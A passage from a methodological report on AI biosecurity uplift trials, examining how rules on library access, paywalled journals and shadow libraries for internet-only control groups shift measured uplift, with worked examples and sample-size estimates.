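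The internet-only arm also had expert help. The researchers kept participants apart from one another, but when someone in either arm got stuck, an expert offered enough guidance to keep them moving. This makes sense for a pilot, where researchers want to see people attempt every stage, but Active Site's rule did not allow such help.

On the first attempt, one of the five people in the internet-only arm finished all three days, compared with three of the five who had ChatGPT. After second attempts, three people in the internet-only arm and four in the ChatGPT arm had finished. The researchers then tested the samples and confirmed the protein for two people in the internet-only arm and three in the ChatGPT arm. The risk ratio is 3 for first attempts, 1.33 after second attempts and 1.5 for confirmed protein. The last two ratios each reflect a difference of one person, so the pilot gives little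 information about the size of the effect. The researchers describe the results only as consistent with uplift.

They thought the task was too easy, since most people without AI managed it, and they recommend that future studies use tasks that very few people in the control group could finish. If such a task is hard to find, they suggest limiting time, leaving out reagents or mislabelling samples. This would make uplift easier to detect, but the designers would have partly chosen the baseline, so a low success rate would be poor evidence of how far someone could get with the internet in ordinary conditions.

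### Company trials and a different kind of comparison

AI companies also run uplift trials on their own models before release. In Anthropic's May 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 each tested a single model, whereas a real user could check one company's model against another's. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for very small samples, sometimes of only 8 to 10 people.

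A factor like 2.53 can depend heavily on what the control group could read. Suppose the control group scored 20 out of 100 and the model arm scored 50.6. If access to a university library had raised the control group's score to 25 without changing the model arm's, the factor would have been about 2.

Some newer studies have dropped the internet-only group. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The 20 participants worked for five hours, and the comparison group used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available.

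A company deciding whether to publish a model can use this comparison to learn whether people would gain anything from the model that they couldn't already get from a rival. The comparison can't show how much either model helps beyond the web alone, and a long series of such comparisons would run into the "boiling frog" problem. The result also can't go into a table of resource rules, because nobody in the trial worked without AI.

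### The rules compared

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from these studies, because the tasks range from written tests to laboratory work. The studies also differ in which resources they allowed, which is another reason for caution. The table at the end of this section lists the seven rules described so far, with the Active Site trial's rule under Hong and colleagues.

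"Allowed" means that the study names the source, permits everything of that kind, or reports that participants used it. "Forbidden" means that the study bans the source or limits people to something that excludes it. I counted print as forbidden where participants could use only the internet. That limit doesn't settle whether they could ask other people for help, since e-mail is also on the internet. "Not stated" covers everything else, even sources that probably fall under a broad phrase like "internet-based resources", so participants in those studies may well have watched videos or searched patents without anyone objecting.

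I take "any online materials" in the Los Alamos pilot to mean that the control group could read anything free on the open web. I don't think the phrase settles whether they had journal subscriptions or could use shadow libraries, because permission to read a paper doesn't provide access to it, and a government laboratory is unlikely to have meant pirated copies.

All seven studies allowed search engines, but they agree on little else. None of their rules makes clear whether participants could use a subscription to read paywalled journals, and none mentions shadow libraries. Only Hong and colleagues address posting on forums, which they forbid along with creating accounts. In the row on asking other people, I left out teammates, since the teams in the RAND and Meta studies obviously talked among themselves.

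| Type of source | OpenAI | Mouton and colleagues | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Los Alamos pilot | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scientific papers, free to read | Allowed | Allowed | Not stated | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed |
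| Paywalled journals, through a subscription | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Shadow libraries | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Patents | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Public databases | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed |
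| Suppliers' written protocols | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed |
| Videos | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed |
| Reading forums | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed |
| Posting on forums | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Forbidden |
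| Asking other people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed (study's experts only) | Not stated | Not stated | Forbidden |
| Print materials | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI answers in search results | Forbidden | Not stated | Not stated | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not stated | Forbidden |

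## How a wider or narrower rule changes the measured uplift

If one of the seven studies in that table had given every participant a university library login, the internet-only arm would probably have done better. The measured uplift might not have fallen, though, because the model arm would have had the same login and might have gained more from it. The change in uplift also depends on whether the researchers report it as a difference or as a ratio.

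### Both success rates depend on the rule

Call the internet-only arm's success rate C and the model arm's success rate M. Both depend on the resource rule, r, so the two usual measures of uplift depend on it too:

difference(r) = M(r) − C(r)

risk ratio(r) = M(r) ÷ C(r)

When a rule allows both arms one more source, the measured uplift changes by m − c, where c and m are the percentage points the source adds to the success rates of the internet-only arm and the model arm. If c is larger, the source is a substitute for the model and the uplift shrinks. If m is larger, the source is a complement and the uplift grows. Removing a source has the opposite effect, so a rule that excludes a substitute makes the model look more useful.

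A source is a substitute for the model if it provides some of the same help. If a textbook chapter and a model both explain a technique well, the chapter adds little for someone who has already asked the model. A source is a complement if it is more useful to someone who has a model. For example, a novice may get nothing from a specialist paper they can't follow, but a model could explain it to them. A source can also be a complement because it corrects the model. In the Active Site trial, models recommended the wrong DNA fragments for cloning, and a reference that exposed the mistake would have been most useful to the people who received that advice.

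The same source can substitute for the model in one study and complement it in another, depending partly on what the model can do with the source. OpenAI ran GPT-4 without browsing or data-analysis tools, so the model could use a paper only if the participant copied text into the conversation. A library login would be more useful alongside a model that can read whole papers.

Unlike the difference, the risk ratio rises only if m ÷ c is greater than the ratio the study started with, M ÷ C. (Cross-multiplying (M + m) ÷ (C + c) > M ÷ C and simplifying gives m ÷ c > M ÷ C.) If a model triples the success rate, for example, a new source has to add more than three points to the model arm for every point it adds to the internet-only arm to raise the ratio. A source that adds two points for every one increases the difference but lowers the ratio.

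This assumes that both arms get the source. If only the internet-only arm gets it, measured uplift falls by the full c points, and if only the model arm gets it, uplift rises by the full m points. Meta did something close to the second when it gave its Llama 3 system hundreds of papers. Gupta and colleagues write that the group without Amazon's model "instead" received web search, so it is unclear whether the group with the model could also search.

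Rules that limit sources by date can cause a similar problem. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, some researchers define the control group's web as "2023 level online resources" to keep AI out. That rule also excludes every paper, video and forum thread published since. If the model arm can still read those, the measured uplift includes the benefit of reading them.

### Worked examples

The numbers in this table are invented. Each pair of rows describes one study run under two rules, with the same model, tasks and kind of participant.

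| Study and rule | Internet-only arm | Model arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute: open web | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| Substitute: library access added | 20% | 32% | 12 points | 1.6 |
| Complement: open web | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| Complement: library access added | 12% | 25% | 13 points | 2.1 |
| Measures disagree: open web | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 |
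| Measures disagree: library access added | 15% | 40% | 25 points | 2.7 |

In the substitute example, the task might be a set of written questions whose answers appear in paywalled review articles. Library access doubles the internet-only arm's success rate but adds only two points in the model arm, because the model learned most of that material in training. A company would report that its model triples the success rate if it ran the study on the open web, but raises it by 60% if it gave both arms library logins.

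Both reports would be correct. The first gives the model's uplift for someone with no library account and the second gives it for a student who has one, so neither figure is a property of the model alone.

Access to papers could also complement a model, for example on a task that depends on dense technical papers. Novices without a model might improve only from 10% to 12% when they can open the papers, because they have no help with them. Novices with a model can ask it what a paper means and which parts apply to their problem, so the same access might raise their success rate by ten points. An open-web study would then understate how much the model helps a person with good library access. Researchers who want to avoid underestimating risk often worry about making the control group too strong, but in this case the narrower rule lowers the measured uplift.

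In the last pair of rows, library access adds five percentage points to the internet-only arm's success rate and ten to the model arm's. The model therefore looks more useful when uplift is measured as a difference and less useful when it is measured as a ratio. Both measures are valid. The difference is the number of additional people per hundred who succeed, which helps in estimating how many more capable people there would be. The ratio is the model arm's success rate divided by the internet-only arm's, and headlines usually report it.

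### When hardly anyone succeeds without AI

Changing the rule affects the ratio most when the baseline is low. Suppose 1% of the internet-only arm and 4% of the model arm succeed at a very hard task, a ratio of 4. If the researchers then allow a source that adds two points to each arm, the rates become 3% and 6% and the ratio drops to 2, although the gap is still three points. If the arms had started at 40% and 43%, the same two points would have changed the ratio from 1.075 to 1.071.

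Chance also changes the measured uplift. This table shows how the Active Site trial's result on its core tasks would have changed if a few more or fewer people in the internet-only arm had finished, with the model arm still at 4 out of 77.

| Successes in the internet-only arm | Baseline | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | +1.2 points | 1.32 |
| 4 | 5.3% | −0.1 points | 0.99 |
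| 5 (observed) | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| 6 | 7.9% | −2.7 points | 0.66 |
| 7 | 9.2% | −4.0 points | 0.56 |

Each additional success changes the difference by 1.3 points, but it changes the ratio by 0.33 at the top of the table and by 0.10 at the bottom. A change of two successes is enough to shift the model's apparent effect from holding novices back to helping them by a third. On the cell culture task, 42 people in the internet-only arm succeeded, and two fewer successes would have raised the ratio only from 1.25 to 1.31.

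A standard approximation shows where the uncertainty comes from. The 95% interval for a risk ratio runs roughly from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

k = exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀))

Here a and b are the numbers of successes in the model arm and the internet-only arm, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in those arms. When successes are rare, 1/a and 1/b are much larger than the other terms, so the precision of the ratio depends almost entirely on how many people succeeded. Nearly the same number of people took part in the core-task and cell culture comparisons, but k is about 3.6 for the core tasks, with four and five successes, and about 1.3 for cell culture, with 53 and 42.

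Pooling data across tasks can make the estimated ratio more stable. Hong and colleagues used a pooled model to estimate the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), compared with a raw ratio of 0.79. The pooled estimate is probably more reliable, as long as AI affects the five tasks in related ways.

If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined. In Zhang and colleagues' study, neither arm scored on one coding task. That task was too hard to measure the effect of the model or the rule, so the zero difference between the arms is not evidence of no uplift.

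High baselines, by contrast, limit how large the ratio can be. In the trial, 55.3% of the internet-only arm succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone in the model arm had succeeded. If a wider rule had raised that baseline to 80%, the maximum would have been 1.25, the same ratio the trial found.

The Los Alamos researchers advise using tasks that very few people in a control group could finish, but a handful of people, or one extra database, could halve the ratios these tasks produce. A study that uses such tasks should publish both groups' success rates and the counts behind them, so readers can see how much of a large ratio comes from a tiny denominator.

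### Evidence that models displace searching

If participants with a model stop using other sources, allowing another source will help them less than it helps the internet-only arm. Two studies have recorded what participants looked at.

In OpenAI's study, both biologists and students opened fewer web pages per question when they had GPT-4. They were not faster with the model, so they seem to have used it in the time they would have spent searching. OpenAI let participants choose which tools to use. A small share of the GPT-4 group never used the model, and some others used only the model and submitted no websites.

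How much participants rely on the model affects how the model arm's success rate, M(r), responds to the rule. A wider choice of websites doesn't help someone who relies entirely on the model, but it helps someone who ignores the model as much as it helps a person in the internet-only arm. M(r) averages over these people and everyone in between, so adding a website will usually change it less than it changes the internet-only arm's success rate, C(r), unless people who use both the model and the internet get something extra from the combination.

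The model arm in the Active Site trial also ran fewer internet searches than the internet-only arm, and used the models more than any single website. Participants with models still spent a lot of time on video sites. They may have wanted to see lab techniques as well as read about them, and the models gave them mostly text.

Hong and colleagues also published an analysis that comes close to testing whether YouTube was a substitute for the model. They asked whether participants who searched YouTube more were more likely to succeed at cell culture. In the internet-only arm, each standard deviation of extra searching was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.99 to 2.67). In the model arm, it was associated with 1.08 times the odds (0.52 to 2.30). If YouTube was a substitute, we would expect this pattern, because videos would matter more to people who can't ask a model.

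The evidence is weak, however. Chance could easily explain the gap between those two figures (p = 0.38), and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They also did not assign participants to watch more or fewer videos, so the participants who searched most may have been the most persistent, and that persistence could explain their success.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that responses from people with AI listed about 0.4 more sources each than responses from people without it. They used language models to code the participants' written responses, with the study arm hidden. The two arms did not differ significantly in how often they did independent research. These results suggest that AI added to people's reading, but the longer lists could overstate the effect because a model can list references that nobody opens.

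Fewer searches also don't prove that the web had become less valuable. A person may open two pages instead of ten because the model named the right two, in which case the pages and the model were useful in combination. Or they may skip a page that would have saved them from a wrong answer. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much each source improved results, which counts of pages and searches don't measure.

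After each task, participants in the model arm of Zhang and colleagues' study chose the most useful kind of help they had received. Explaining concepts came first at 35%, followed by finding information at 25%, while 12% chose spotting errors. More reading material would probably substitute for a model that people use to find information, but it could make a model that people use for explanations more valuable, because there would be more to explain. A library could therefore have the first effect on some participants and the second on others in the same study, and the measured effect would be the net result.

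### The handed-out paper

Researchers may measure no uplift when they widen the rule a long way, as happened on the 13-hour virology problem in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key paper for that problem and allowed up to two hours to study it. The internet-only arm did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. This was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which people with models did not do better.

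The researchers write that handing out the paper "likely compresses the potential uplift window", because it gave people the most important resource at the start. They say the task became interpreting a paper, with or without AI help, instead of starting with a literature search. If a model's main contribution would have been to find that paper, giving it to everyone removed most of the benefit the model could have provided.

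Tests of models working alone give some support for this. Those models did not receive the paper, but with web access they consistently found and cited the right literature. A participant with a model could presumably have done the same, while a novice searching alone might have spent hours without recognising which paper mattered.

But the study had no group that tackled the problem without the paper, so the explanation is a guess. This task also differed in other ways. Only 15 people attempted it. The instructions left out a required section, so the researchers scored the last part on seven criteria instead of ten. Some models refused most of the prompts when the researchers tested them alone, and refusals may have hindered the participants too. The model arm did better on one of the six parts and worse on three, which doesn't look like a single effect across the whole task.

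The other long coding problems show how much the task matters. On one, for which Zhang and colleagues don't report handing out a paper, the internet-only arm averaged 16.7% and the model arm 77.8%. That contrast fits the explanation about the paper, but we would also expect it from two tasks that make different demands on people. The coding task on which nobody scored came from the same set and had the same kind of participant and the same web rule.

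The result suggests a risk in study design. Researchers sometimes give both arms background material so that everyone starts from the same place. If the model's advantage lies in supplying that background, the researchers have given the internet-only arm part of the treatment.

### Crossing two rules with two arms

An experiment could measure the effect of the rule directly. Researchers would choose two resource rules, such as the open web and the open web plus a university library, and randomly assign each participant to one of four groups. Here are the groups with the success rates from the invented substitute example:

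| | Without a model | With a model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Open web and library | 20% | 32% | 12 points |

Comparing the cells in a row gives the uplift under one rule, and comparing the cells in a column gives the effect of the library on people without a model (ten points) or with one (two points). The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the difference between the two uplifts, 12 − 20 = −8 points. A negative interaction means the library is a substitute for the model, and a positive one means it is a complement. Researchers can also divide one risk ratio by the other, and 1.6 ÷ 3.0 is about 0.53.

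None of the seven studies used this design, and each used a single rule for its whole internet-only arm on any given task. The three groups in Amazon's study differed in when they received the model. OpenAI reports taking phones only from its biologists, but they also differed from its students in training and in their version of GPT-4, so the effect of the phones can't be isolated. Zhang and colleagues gave out a paper for only one task, so the resource changed along with the task.

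Cost is the obvious obstacle. An interaction is much harder to detect than an ordinary difference, because it combines the random error of four groups and is often smaller than the uplift itself. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × (sum of p × (1 − p) over the groups) ÷ (effect)²

where p is each group's success rate, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 20-point uplift on the open web takes about 60 people in each of two groups, or 120 in total. Detecting the 8-point change in uplift takes about 830 in each of four groups, or 3,300 in total. That is more than six times as many people as Amazon recruited for the largest planning study.

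*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends paying particular attention to power and precision when studying interactions. It also sets a stricter significance level, 0.005, for new causal claims. Under that standard, the same experiment would need about 5,600 people, and a laboratory trial of that size is unlikely.

Text tasks are more promising because one person can answer many questions. Each participant could work under all four conditions in a random order, much as Zhang and colleagues' non-scientists worked under two. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability between participants, which account for much of the random error. Marks out of ten would also give more information than pass or fail. However, participants would still remember what they learned from the library when they moved to a condition that forbids it.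 Using written questions on unrelated subjects would limit this problem, but it would remain in a study where participants spend eight weeks learning to grow cells.

A smaller experiment could still set a lower limit on the uplift under the wider rule. Researchers could run the usual two arms under the narrow rule and add an internet-only group with library access. If library access doesn't lower the model arm's success rate, that rate is at least as high under the wider rule as under the narrow one. In the substitute example, the uplift with library access would then be at least 30 − 20 = 10 points, and the risk ratio at least 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. The true values are 12 points and 1.6, so the limits are close. In the complement example, the lower limit would be 3 points and the true value 13, so the limit would be a poor estimate of how much the model adds for someone with a library.

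The extra group would need to be fairly large, because detecting a rise in the baseline from 10% to 20% takes about 200 people in each internet-only group. But it would not need access to an unreleased model or dangerous answers from one, so a university could run the comparison on harmless tasks without an AI company's help.

Either experiment would measure the effect of permission to use a source, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. If only one student in ten with a library login opened a paywalled article, the login might barely change the success rate, even if the articles helped their readers a lot. The effect of permission is the right quantity for predicting how a real group of students would do, but it probably understates how much access would help a determined person, so the researchers would also need to record which students opened which sources.

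## Paywalled journals, library subscriptions and shadow libraries

A library login helps participants only with papers they can't already read. The share of papers that anyone can read for free has grown, so an "internet only" rule gives a novice access to more of the scientific literature now than it did when RAND and OpenAI ran the first planning studies. How much more depends on the field, the age of the papers and what counts as free.

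### Four levels of access

| Level | What the participant can read | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | The title and a short summary | Anyone with a web connection |
| Open-access copy | The full text of papers that have a free copy | Anyone with a web connection |
| Institutional subscription | Also the full text of journals that the institution pays for | Students and staff with a library login |
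| Shadow library | The full text of most older papers, paywalled or not | Anyone willing to ignore copyright, unless the site is blocked |

Almost everyone has the first level of access. PubMed, the index that the Active Site trial allowed, contains more than 39 million short references but hosts no articles itself, according to *Is it worth publishing Open Access?*. In *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026), PubMed supplied an abstract for 99.35% of a sample of 4,000 papers. An abstract usually gives the main result and perhaps a sentence on how the researchers got it. That may be enough to answer a written question about what a study found. Someone who wants to repeat the work needs the methods section, which they can't see if the paper is paywalled.

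Open-access copies come in several kinds. In a "gold" journal every article is free to read, and in a "hybrid" journal the author or their institution has paid to make a particular article free. "Diamond" journals charge neither readers nor authors. "Bronze" articles are free on the publisher's website without a clear licence, sometimes only for a while. A "green" copy is in a public archive, often as the author's accepted manuscript without the journal's typesetting. The main archive for biology is PubMed Central, which has offered free full-text articles to the public since 2000 (*About PMC*). A novice who reaches a paywalled article on the publisher's website may not realise that a green copy exists elsewhere. PubMed links to many of these copies and can filter for free articles, so two participants with identical access may read different amounts if only one knows about the filter.

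The third level varies by institution, because no library subscribes to every journal. Hong and colleagues recruited partly through advertisements at universities around Boston, where some libraries are far larger than others. Even if all their students had been able to log in, they would not all have had access to the same journals.

People without a subscription can also buy single articles or ask an author for a copy. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025), researchers e-mailed authors to request their recent paywalled papers, varying the requester's name, country, university and stated purpose. They found evidence of racial and institutional bias in who got access. A novice without a university affiliation would probably get fewer replies than a student.

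### How much is free to read

There is no definitive figure for the share of biomedical papers that are free to read. Céspedes, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Funders' open access mandates*, counted about 10.2 million biomedical papers published from 2009 to 2024 and checked which were free as of 2025. The publisher Elsevier gives shares by field in *Open access insights on disciplinary and global growth*. *Where do I submit my next paper?*, a guide for authors, gives an estimate for papers added to PubMed. The *OA Dashboard* from STM, a trade association of publishers, covers all fields together.

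| Source | Papers counted | Free to read |
|---|---|---|
| Céspedes and colleagues | Biomedical, 2009–2024 | 43.5% |
| *Open access insights on disciplinary and global growth* | Medicine, 2023 | 43% |
| *Open access insights on disciplinary and global growth* | Life sciences, 2023 | 39% |
| *Where do I submit my next paper?* | Added to PubMed in 2023 | At least 60% |
| STM | All fields, 2025 | 50% |

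The figures for 2023 differ by 17 points or more, probably because they count different papers and different kinds of free copy. The lowest figures come from a company that sells subscriptions, and the highest is an estimate that the guide takes from other work. The chance that a recent biomedical paper has a free copy is roughly 40% to 60%.

The share is lower for older papers. Across all fields, Céspedes and colleagues found that only about a quarter of papers were free until 2020, when the biomedical share rose by almost half. They also cite estimates that publishers' policies would let authors put over 80% of research in public archives, so much of the paywalled literature is closed only because nobody has deposited a copy. *Equity in Orthopaedic Knowledge* found that 27.6% of the 1,000 most cited papers in orthopaedic surgery were free. None of those from the 1980s were free, compared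 with 41.2% from the 2010s and 63.6% from 2020 onwards. The papers a field relies on most can therefore be harder to access than its newest ones.

These shares overstate the difficulty of some tasks and understate the difficulty of others. Suppose that a share s of the relevant papers is free and that a participant needs k of them. If each paper's status is independent of the others, the chances are:

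- all k papers are free: s^k
- at least one of the k is free: 1 − (1 − s)^k

If a participant without a library login has a 50% chance of being able to read any given paper, they have a 12.5% chance of being able to read all of three papers and an 87.5% chance of being able to read at least one. A login that raised the chance for each paper to 90% would raise these figures to 73% and 99.9%. The login therefore makes a large difference when a task needs several particular papers, but most people can manage without it when any one of several would do. These figures assume that access to each paper is independent, which may not hold, since papers on one narrow subject often appear in the same few journals, and if one is paywalled the rest may be too.

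Standard techniques such as growing cells fall into the second group, so paywalls probably did little to lower the baseline in the Active Site trial.

### What the 2025 rule at the NIH changed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund a large part of the world's biomedical research. From 2008, they required the researchers they funded to deposit papers in PubMed Central, but let publishers delay free access for up to 12 months. A 2022 White House memorandum asked federal agencies to end such delays, and the NIH announced a new policy in a Federal Register (2024) notice. Under this policy, summarised in NIH's *Public Access Policy Details*, researchers must submit manuscripts accepted by a journal on or after 1 July 2025 as soon as they are accepted, and the manuscripts must be publicly available on the day of publication.

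Very few papers have met that deadline. *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (Wang, 2026) compared NIH-funded articles from January to April 2025 with those from the same months of 2026, about 1,880 in each year. It matched each one to an article from the same journal and month that PubMed did not list as supported by the US government, to subtract any change that would have happened without the rule.

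Four months after publication, PubMed Central had 67.8% of the 2026 NIH-funded articles and 41.7% of the comparison articles. NIH-funded articles were already nearly seven points ahead in 2025, so Wang estimates the effect of the rule at 19.4 percentage points (95% interval 14.3 to 25.2). The same calculation for 2024 and 2025, before the rule, gave a change of 1.4 points, which makes a coincidence less likely. The gain came almost entirely from journals that aren't fully open access. In those journals, the share of articles in PubMed Central rose from 24% to 55% for NIH-funded articles and from 16% to 19% for comparison articles.

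On the day of publication, though, only 0.1% of the 2026 NIH-funded articles were in the archive, and the rule made no detectable difference to availability within a week of publication. Most of the delay came from late deposits. Manuscripts typically reached the archive's submission system 72 days after acceptance, while journals typically published after nine. Even so, the median wait for the author manuscripts that had appeared fell from 374 days to 70. Wang checked only PubMed Central, so some of the missing articles may have been free on the publisher's site.

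For uplift studies, the change is smaller than it first appears. Under the old rule, the same papers were already due to become free after a year, so the new rule mainly opens up the most recent year of NIH-funded work. It also applies to only a minority of papers. In the data that Céspedes and colleagues used, the NIH funded 1.6 million papers across all fields, which would be under 16% of the biomedical total even if all of them were biomedical. If that share still holds, a 19.4-point effect on NIH-funded papers raises the share of all new biomedical papers that are free at four months by about three points at most.

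The rule took effect five days after the Active Site trial began, and the trial ended on 22 August, before the typical manuscript accepted under the new rule would have been submitted to the archive. The trial's baseline therefore reflects access under the embargo. A repeat with the same resource table would give participants slightly more to read, and researchers who repeat the trial should report this difference.

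### Sci-Hub's coverage and legal position

Sci-Hub, which began in 2011, is the best-known shadow library for scientific papers. The standard study of its coverage, *Sci-Hub provides access to nearly all scholarly literature* (Himmelstein, Romero and colleagues, 2018), found that in March 2017 Sci-Hub held 68.9% of the 81.6 million scholarly articles in a registry, and 85.1% of those in subscription journals. It covered a larger share of paywalled articles than the University of Pennsylvania, a wealthy research university, provided to its own staff and students.

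People with library logins use Sci-Hub as well. In *Who's downloading pirated papers? Everyone* (2016), John Bohannon analysed 28 million download requests in Sci-Hub's server records for the six months to February 2016. Some of the heaviest use appeared to come from university campuses in the United States and Europe, where many users presumably had legal access to at least some of what they downloaded. If students normally do this, several undergraduates in an internet-only arm may do it during a study too, unless researchers forbid it or block the site.

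The 2017 figure is a poor guide to what Sci-Hub holds today. In December 2020 Elsevier, Wiley and the American Chemical Society sued Sci-Hub in the Delhi High Court, and the site largely stopped adding new papers while the case continued. The articles it lacks are therefore mostly recent, and recent articles are also the most likely to have free copies. Someone who used both open access and Sci-Hub would have the most trouble getting paywalled papers from the past few years.

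US courts ruled against Sci-Hub, and in 2017 one awarded Elsevier $15 million in damages. Its founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, works outside the United States, and the site kept running. In August 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered internet providers in India to block the site. Such orders apply in only one country, so two studies with the same written rule could give participants different access if one took place in Boston and the other in Bangalore. For their baselines to be comparable, studies have to record both whether they allowed participants to use such sites and whether participants could open them on the study dates.

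### The choice for a study designer

None of the seven studies compared earlier in this report published a policy on shadow libraries, or a reason for not having one. The designer of the next study can choose from at least four rules.

| Rule | Whom the internet-only arm represents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unstated | Whatever mixture of people the study recruited | Nobody can copy the baseline |
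| Forbid and block | Someone who obeys copyright law or can't find a way round it | Baseline may be too low for a determined person |
| Allow | Someone willing to break copyright law | Hard for an institution to approve |
| Supply the papers legally | Someone who can get most papers by some means | Cost, licence terms and delay |

The case for allowing shadow libraries is that anyone prepared to commit a serious crime with biology is unlikely to be deterred by copyright law. A study that bars its control group from these libraries therefore measures the baseline of someone more scrupulous than the people safety researchers worry about. Mouton and colleagues faced a similar problem when they barred their teams from using the dark web and print sources.

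Allowing shadow libraries would make the control group more realistic, but the study may never start, because an ethics board would have to approve a protocol that invites volunteers to break the law. The university would take on some of the legal risk, and so might the volunteers. Some volunteers would refuse on principle, so the group would not all be using the same resources.

Sponsors have their own reasons to object to shadow libraries. Hong and colleagues report that an independent review board approved the Active Site trial's protocol and every amendment, and that two funders each had a representative on the advisory board. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and Meta. In the summer of 2025, authors were suing both companies over books from shadow libraries. The Forum seems very unlikely to fund a trial that sends undergraduates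 to a shadow library.

Forbidding shadow libraries is the rule that institutions can defend, but either forbidding or allowing them can affect the measured uplift, because the papers may substitute for the model or complement it. If the study's rules don't mention shadow libraries, some participants will use them and others will assume that they mustn't.

The fourth rule seems to have received less attention than it deserves. Researchers could give both arms legal access to nearly everything, either through a library login or through a request desk where staff fetch any paper a participant names. Sci-Hub's coverage in 2017 was somewhat better than a major university's, so a good library would be slightly worse than Sci-Hub for older papers, but it would be better for new ones. Nobody would have to break the law, and the desk would also record who asked for which paper, which a written rule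 alone wouldn't do.

Library licences generally limit use to an institution's own members, so participants might need temporary membership, which would take negotiation. A request desk adds delay, which matters little over eight weeks but could spoil a five-hour session. The staff would have to hand over papers without commenting on them, or the internet-only arm would be getting expert help. If participants know that every request is logged, some may request fewer papers than they would have read in private.

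If the budget allows only one rule for both arms, the most defensible plan is probably to forbid and block shadow libraries and give everyone access to a good library. If no library is available, the designers should state that the baseline describes a person who can read only the open literature, so that readers can decide whether that is the person they are worried about.

### What the models may have read

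Both arms may face the same paywalls, but the model arm has help from a system that may have been trained on text neither arm can open. Two court cases and several commercial deals show how this could happen.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He ruled that training a model on the authors' books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle the claim over the pirated library before trial. It would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

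Two days after that ruling, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries and used them to train Llama, the model family it also tested in its uplift study. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had not produced enough evidence that the models harmed the market for their books. He stressed that the decision covered only those authors and did not make Meta's practice lawful in general. A separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated files while downloading them remained open.

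Companies have also paid publishers for access. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft with an initial fee of about $10 million. Wiley reported $23 million in the same year from licensing content to a technology company it did not name.

This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that some models have learned from scholarly text that the public would have to pay for, but it doesn't establish that a model can give a participant the method from a particular paywalled article. Both lawsuits were about books, many of them novels and popular non-fiction. The licensing announcements don't specify which journals, if any, were used to train which models. A licence held by Microsoft would not benefit a model arm that used Claude or ChatGPT unless the model's developer also had one.

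Even if an article was in the training data, the model may be unable to reproduce it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better, and doesn't store a copy of each article. The model tends to retain what appears many times and to lose or blur what appears once. In the Meta case, an expert used prompts designed to make Llama repeat the authors' books, and never got more than 50 words from any of them. This test doesn't rule out that a model remembers the substance of a method without its wording, but laboratory methods depend on exact quantities and times, which are easy to get slightly wrong. In the Active Site trial, models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents for cloning, so a model may offer a method even if it hasn't learned the right one.

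Researchers could test whether a model gives indirect access to paywalled papers, using harmless questions and no human participants. They would ask the model, without web access, one set of questions whose answers appear only in paywalled papers and a matching set whose answers appear in open ones. A third set, from papers published after the model's training data ends, would show how often it gets such questions right by reasoning or luck. If the model did no better on the paywalled set than on the third set, indirect access would be a minor concern for that model. If it did as well on the paywalled set as on the open one, the paywall would do little to keep the material from the model's users. The test couldn't show where the model learned a fact, which may have come from a pirated copy, a licensed one, or a free review article that repeats it.

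An uplift study is still valid when the model gives indirect access to paywalled papers. A real user would benefit from the same training, so that benefit belongs in the measured uplift. But part of the uplift may come from getting around paywalls, and part from explaining, planning and answering questions. The paywall part should shrink if the papers become free or the comparison group gets a library login, while the rest may not. Policymakers who want to know how long the uplift will last would need separate estimates of the two parts, and the most direct way to get them is to add an internet-only group with library access.

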